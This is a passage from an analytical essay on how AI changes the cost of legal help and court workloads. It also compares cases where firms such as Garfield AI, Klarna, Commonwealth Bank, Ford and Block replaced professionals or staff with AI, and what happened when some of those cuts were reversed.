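Cheap answers could also stop some bad lawsuits. Suppose a debt collector pays $100 to file a weak $1,000 claim and wins by default 70 percent of the time. If it drops the claim whenever the defendant answers, it still makes $600 on average. Now suppose that every defendant answers, and that proving the claim would cost another $400 and succeed only 30 percent of the time. Filing and trying to prove the claim would lose the collector $200 on average, so it does better not to sue. In this case the defendant's AI lowers the two sides' combined spending.

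The benefit is less certain when a poor person faces a rich opponent who uses the same AI. Suppose one of the two business partners can spend only $5,000, which buys ten pages at $500 each. The other partner's best response is to file 53, and the poorer partner wins about 16 percent of the time. If AI cuts the cost of a page to $50, the poorer partner files 100 pages, the richer one files 532, and the poorer partner's chance of winning is still 16 percent. In this example, cheaper pages help the poorer partner only if the court limits how much the richer one can file. With a limit of 100 pages each, the poorer partner's chance rises to 50 percent.

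More people defending themselves also means more work for judges. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will increase the number of lawsuits two- to fivefold, which Curl and colleagues describe as a very rough but conservative estimate. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and annual filings double from 1,000 to 2,000. After three years the court has a backlog of 3,000 cases, and someone who files a new case will wait about three years for a decision.

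It is hard to tell how much of this increase has already happened, because court records don't normally show whether a litigant used AI. Charlotin's database of AI-invented material shows that many people who represent themselves use AI, but not how many of them have filed sound documents.

Courts have handled a surge of cheap lawsuits badly before. Debt collection suits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, as technology made them cheap to file, and some courts handed cases to assistants or accepted weak evidence. Of the defendants in these suits, 70 percent now lose by default. If half of those defendants answered instead, 4 million suits would produce 1.4 million more contested cases. Some collectors would drop their claims, but courts would have to hear the rest.

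Hiring more judges is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. Arbel calculates that moving all American funding for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the $9.4 billion federal court system would raise the courts' capacity by at most 30 percent, when it would probably need to double. Moving the money would also take help away from the people cheaper legal services are supposed to benefit.

Courts could use AI themselves, and an early report suggests it is helping Brazilian courts resolve cases faster. The two sides in a dispute could also choose quick arbitration by an AI, and anyone who wanted a human judge would keep the right to one. A person disputing a $1,000 debt might prefer an answer this week to a judge's decision in three years. Curl and colleagues see advantages in this as long as the choice is voluntary, but companies often put arbitration clauses in contracts that customers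 can't negotiate.

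## Where replacement has worked and where it was reversed

Some clients and employers have tried to do without professionals instead of waiting for them to charge less. The table compares eight attempts, from tax software that millions of people use every year to a law firm that closed after three years.

| Attempt | Price before and after | Who checks the work | Who pays for mistakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
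| Tax software instead of a paid preparer | $236 on average, then $0 to $110 | The software, the taxpayer and the tax authority | The taxpayer | Very widely used, but professionals still file about half of all returns |
| Garfield AI, an English law firm for small debts | Often no affordable lawyer, then £2 for a letter and £50 for a claim form | The client and supervising solicitors | The firm and its insurer | More than 600 claims in about a year |
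| DoNotPay, a "robot lawyer" | A lawyer's fee, then a subscription | No lawyers, according to the regulator | The customer, unless a regulator steps in | Paid $193,000 and had to stop its claims |
| Atrium, a law firm joined to a software company | Ordinary legal fees, then lower ones | Its own lawyers | The law firm | Closed in 2020 |
| Klarna's customer-service chatbot | 32 cents per transaction, then 19 cents | Customers, and human agents in harder cases | Klarna | Kept the chatbot and brought back some people |
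| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot | 45 salaries, then the bot | Callers and the remaining staff | The bank | Reversed within weeks |
| Ford's automated quality systems | Fewer experts, but higher repair costs | Engineers, once Ford brought them in | Ford | Added about 350 veteran engineers |
| Block's layoffs | The pay of over 4,000 people, then AI tools for the rest | The remaining staff | Block | Rehired about four people in the first weeks |

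### Tax returns and small debts

Tax software is much older than language models. It takes users through the questions a paid preparer would ask, fills in the forms and does the arithmetic. By late April 2026, Americans had filed 65.3 million self-prepared returns electronically and professionals had filed 73.9 million, according to the IRS's *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026). Twelve years earlier the figures were 46 million and 70 million, according to Don't Mess With Taxes (2014), a tax blog. So self-prepared returns grew by 42 percent and professionals' returns by 6 percent.

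But much of that growth came from people who stopped filing on paper. The IRS had received about 15.2 million paper returns by that point in 2014 and only 3 million in 2026. If taxpayers prepared all of these paper returns themselves, the professionals' share of all returns fell only from 53 to 52 percent, but it fell further if professionals prepared some of the 2014 paper returns. Over a full year, paid preparers still file more than half of all electronic returns, according to the Tax Policy Center's *We Don't Know How Many People File Their Taxes For Free*.

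About half of taxpayers still pay a person to prepare their returns, even though many of them could use software for free. ThePricer (2026) lists free guided software for people with incomes up to $89,000, and commercial versions for up to $110. Despite this free competition, preparers raised their average base fee for an ordinary return by 46 percent in two years, from $162 to $236, according to CPA Trendlines' *Outlook 2026* (2026). Many of their clients presumably have complicated finances or don't want to do the work, and cheaper software does little to solve either problem.

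Tax software works well for simple returns because tax law specifies what belongs in each box, and the IRS can compare the wages on a return with what the employer reported. The taxpayer is responsible for mistakes, but these are usually small for someone with one job and no business. The assignments that the best AI model passed in about one attempt in ten were much harder because the model had to find problems nobody had pointed out.

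Garfield AI takes a similar approach to debts of up to £10,000. The SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised it in 2025 as the first firm there to provide legal services purely through AI. It charges £2 for a "polite chaser", £7.50 for a formal letter before a lawsuit and £50 for a claim form with the details of the claim, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*. A creditor who needs all three pays £59.50, plus court fees.

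Before approving Garfield, the SRA checked how the firm would control quality. The client has to authorise every step, and the software can't propose case law, which removes the risk of invented precedents without needing a model that never invents any. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes a hybrid that combines a language model with an expert system, which is software that follows rules written by specialists, in this case the rules of civil procedure.

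After just over a year, Garfield's users had started more than 600 claims and recovered £500,000, according to figures from the firm in the Law Gazette. That is an average of at most about £830 per claim, too little to pay a solicitor for many hours. The Law Society of Scotland describes this as a niche where ordinary representation isn't economic. The main alternative to using Garfield is writing off the debt, so Garfield has probably taken very little work from lawyers.

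Even lawyers find their own time too expensive to spend on such debts. Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* reports that 60 percent of the law firms using Garfield were chasing money owed to themselves, not to their clients.

Garfield's first victory at trial still needed a human lawyer. A freelancer used the service to sue a hospitality business for unpaid fees and to answer its counterclaim. Garfield then hired a junior barrister for the three-hour hearing, where the business also had a barrister. The freelancer won £7,000. Philip Young, the firm's co-founder, said that AI "did not replace the judge, the barrister or the legal system".

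### Two legal start-ups that failed

Like Garfield, DoNotPay sold cheap automated legal help, but it promised far more with far less checking. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that DoNotPay hadn't hired any lawyers to test the quality of its legal features. The company advertised that it could check a small business's website for violations of federal and state law using only the customer's email address, which the FTC called false or misleading. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

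The order covers people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and most of that period came before GPT-4. A current model could write much better letters, but a company would still have to test it before comparing it with a lawyer.

Justin Kan, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, started Atrium in 2017 to provide legal services at lower prices than traditional firms, using software to make its lawyers more efficient. It raised $75 million. In January 2020 it laid off many of its lawyers and planned to rely more on contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Atrium Law to Continue as Small Firm After Tech Business Closes*. Two months later Kan closed the technology company and dismissed its roughly 100 remaining employees, according to LawNext (2020). A handful of lawyers continued as an ordinary small firm.

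Kan said he no longer saw a path forward for the business, according to the Global Legal Post's *'Don't build a services company'*. Thomson Reuters reported that Gabriel Shapiro, one of the lawyers Atrium let go, complained that it had pushed down rates and quality instead of making lawyers more efficient. Shapiro may have had reasons to be critical, but his complaint fits the outcome. A firm that cuts its prices before it cuts its lawyers' hours has to cover the difference, and Atrium used investors' money to do so.

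Atrium closed more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so its failure is very weak evidence about AI. Its software could organise documents and manage a process, but lawyers still had to do most of the drafting. A firm with the same plan would start with far lower costs today.

Law360's *How A Partner-Only Law Firm Uses AI To Replace Associates* describes a firm run by Michael Pierson and Joel Ferdinand that has only partners and uses AI in place of junior lawyers. Whether that saves clients money depends on how long the partners spend checking the AI's work and what they charge for that time. Firms like this have an opportunity because most of their rivals haven't changed their pricing. In a survey cited in LawFuel's *What Will Clients Still Pay Lawyers For* (2026), 71 percent of in-house lawyers expected their outside firms to change how they charge as they use more AI, but only 28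 percent of law firms said they had done so.

### Klarna's partial retreat

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is one of the best-known examples of a company that replaced people with AI and regretted it. It changed course but kept most of the automation.

In early 2024 Klarna announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers settled their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by a quarter, according to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. These are the company's own figures. In May 2025 Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said there had been "too much focus on cost".

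The chatbot's share of the work kept growing anyway. Siemiatkowski said that by late 2025 it did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Business Analytics Review, a newsletter, says cost per transaction fell about 40 percent over two years, but service in complicated cases got worse.

Some of the chatbot's early weaknesses were temporary. At launch, it couldn't tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service. Within about a year it could, and it took on the work of about 100 more agents, according to Big Technology. Its early failure was therefore poor evidence that such questions needed a person.

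Klarna could also reverse course at little expense because the 700 agents worked for outside companies. Siemiatkowski said on a podcast that they had moved to other clients, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna now recruits some of its own customers to answer questions when they have time, much as Uber recruits drivers. It presents human help as a "VIP experience", while the chatbot handles simple questions such as whether a payment has arrived. A company can charge extra for human contact, or use it to keep its best customers, even if the machine's answers are just as accurate.

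Klarna's wider job cuts are harder to attribute to AI. Since the end of 2022, its revenue has grown 104 percent while operating expenses have fallen 8 percent and headcount 49 percent, according to Klarna, which credits AI. But Siemiatkowski has said that AI wasn't the only cause. The company stopped hiring, and 15 to 20 percent of its staff leave each year, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would shrink by 28 to 36 percent in two years and 39 to 49 percent in three. Managers can freeze hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. AI may still have helped Klarna serve more customers without replacing the people who left, but the headcount figure doesn't measure how much it helped.

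### Reversals at a bank and a carmaker

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. It told the union that the bot had reduced the number of calls staff had to take, but the union disputed this, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. After weeks of pressure, the bank admitted an error, Information Age reported. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes a statement in which the bank said it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and the jobs "were not redundant". The bank apologised and let the workers stay.

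This kind of mistake is easy to make because a bot can take 20 percent of calls without reducing the staff's work by 20 percent. Suppose staff answer 10,000 calls a week before the bot is introduced. If the total then rises to 11,000 and a quarter of the bot's callers ring back to speak to a person, the staff still have to answer 9,350 calls, only 6.5 percent fewer than before. Klarna's figure for repeat inquiries was therefore more useful than its count of conversations. With a better voice bot, fewer callers would ring back, but the bank would still have needed to count the calls properly before cutting jobs.

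Ford had come to rely heavily on automated systems to check the quality of its designs, but they didn't work as well as it expected. Over three years it hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers to find weak points before parts reached the factory, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). Charles Poon, a vice-president at Ford, said the company had wrongly thought that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough.

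Experienced engineers know how parts have failed before, and design requirements may not mention those failures. A more capable model would help only if somebody gave it records of them or let it find them. Ford's systems also date back several years, so newer systems may not have some of their weaknesses.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said the change had reduced warranty and recall costs by "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. Even a saving of only $200 million would be about $570,000 for each of the 350 engineers. An expensive checker can easily be worth the money when a missed fault leads to a recall.

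Ford counted promotions and new hires among the 350, so not all of them were people getting their old jobs back. The company also still uses AI. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI, together with the experts, had been an important part of Ford's quality gains (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*).

### Job cuts that companies attribute to AI

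In February 2026 Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it was laying off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the layoffs to AI tools, which he said had "changed what it means to build and run a company". Block's shares jumped more than 20 percent before the market opened (Kurtenbach, 2026).

According to Fortune (2026), Dorsey later said that managers had chosen the number by asking how few people they needed to keep the service running, to satisfy regulators, and to grow as they had promised investors while rebuilding the company around AI. They could have asked the first two questions before AI existed, and might have found that the company had too many people. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly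 Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Managers also have a good reason to attribute ordinary cuts to AI when investors reward AI-related cuts.

According to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026), Block rehired about four people within weeks, and one of them said the company had blamed a "clerical error". Those rehired were about one in a thousand of the people laid off. In August, Dorsey said the company was releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone (American Banker, 2026).

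Block's profits are good, but they don't show that AI replaced 4,000 people. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reports that adjusted operating income rose 92 percent to $923 million in the third quarter of 2026, and credits almost all of the increase to Cash App's lending business. Gross profit rose by about $580 million and operating income by about $440 million, so the costs that separate the two must have grown by about $140 million, even without the people who had left.

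Growing loan losses may be hiding a large saving on pay. At the median American developer's salary, 4,000 people cost about $136 million a quarter, and Block's staff probably cost more. The layoffs may well have been a good decision for the company, but a business lending 40 percent more than a year earlier would often report higher profits whether or not AI had taken over anyone's work.

### How common reversals are

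Nobody knows how often companies reverse AI-related cuts. Companies like to announce savings but don't always announce reversals, as Bussewitz notes. Reporters, however, pay special attention to embarrassing reversals.

SHL, a company that sells recruitment tests, surveyed employed adults, including 1,029 in the United States, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). Of the Americans surveyed, 19.1 percent said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return. The headline of Hong's *‘AI rebounding’* (2026) wrongly presents this as a share of the workers who had been replaced, with nearly 20 percent of them being asked back.

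Among about 160 million employed Americans, that share would be roughly 30 million people. Dismissals on that scale would be obvious in the employment statistics, which show nothing like it. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced. The survey is reasonable evidence that people have heard of such reversals, but it doesn't reliably show how many have happened.

The research firm Forrester found that 55 percent of employers regretted cutting jobs because of AI. It expects employers to quietly reverse half of these layoffs by hiring workers abroad or at lower pay, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* (Stan, 2026). If that forecast is right, many reversals will still save the employer money. A company that dismisses someone on $100,000, finds that the AI can't do the job and hires a replacement for $60,000 still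 spends $40,000 less on salary.

### What the successes have in common

Tax software, Garfield and Klarna's chatbot each do a narrow kind of work many times. Their output can be checked against something definite, such as the tax rules, the court's procedure or the customer's payment record. The same is true of document review for lawsuits. Repetition spreads the cost of building and testing a system over many cases, and it lets the operator measure how often the system fails.

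The possible loss is usually small as well, because Garfield only accepts claims of up to £10,000, while a lawyer in a $50 million dispute has no such limit. If the system ruined one claim in 200, the expected loss would be £50 on the largest claim it accepts and about £4 on a claim of £830. An insurer can cover that without making the service too expensive.

It also helps if somebody other than the user accepts responsibility for mistakes, but this doesn't seem essential. Garfield's solicitors answer for its mistakes and Klarna answers for its chatbot's, whereas people who use tax software are responsible for their own returns. They accept this because the risk is small and the alternative costs $236.

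The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot met all these conditions, but the replacement still failed. It handled many similar calls, most mistakes would have been minor, and the bank was responsible for them. The conditions make it possible for a machine to do the work, but an employer can still misjudge how much work will be left for people. Klarna reduced that risk, perhaps without intending to, because it could buy outside agents' time again. A company that employs its own staff can get some of the same protection by running the AI for a few months before cutting any jobs.

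Block is an exception in the other direction. It cut people in many different jobs, including engineers, whose work often has no definite standard to check against, and a serious failure at a payment company could cost far more than £10,000. Yet it hasn't had to reverse the cut. AI may already be able to replace a much wider range of work than the other cases suggest, Block may have had more people than it needed, or the damage may not have appeared yet. Block made its cut only nine months ago, and as with the outsourced payroll program, the damage from losing experienced developers may stay hidden until the software needs a major change.
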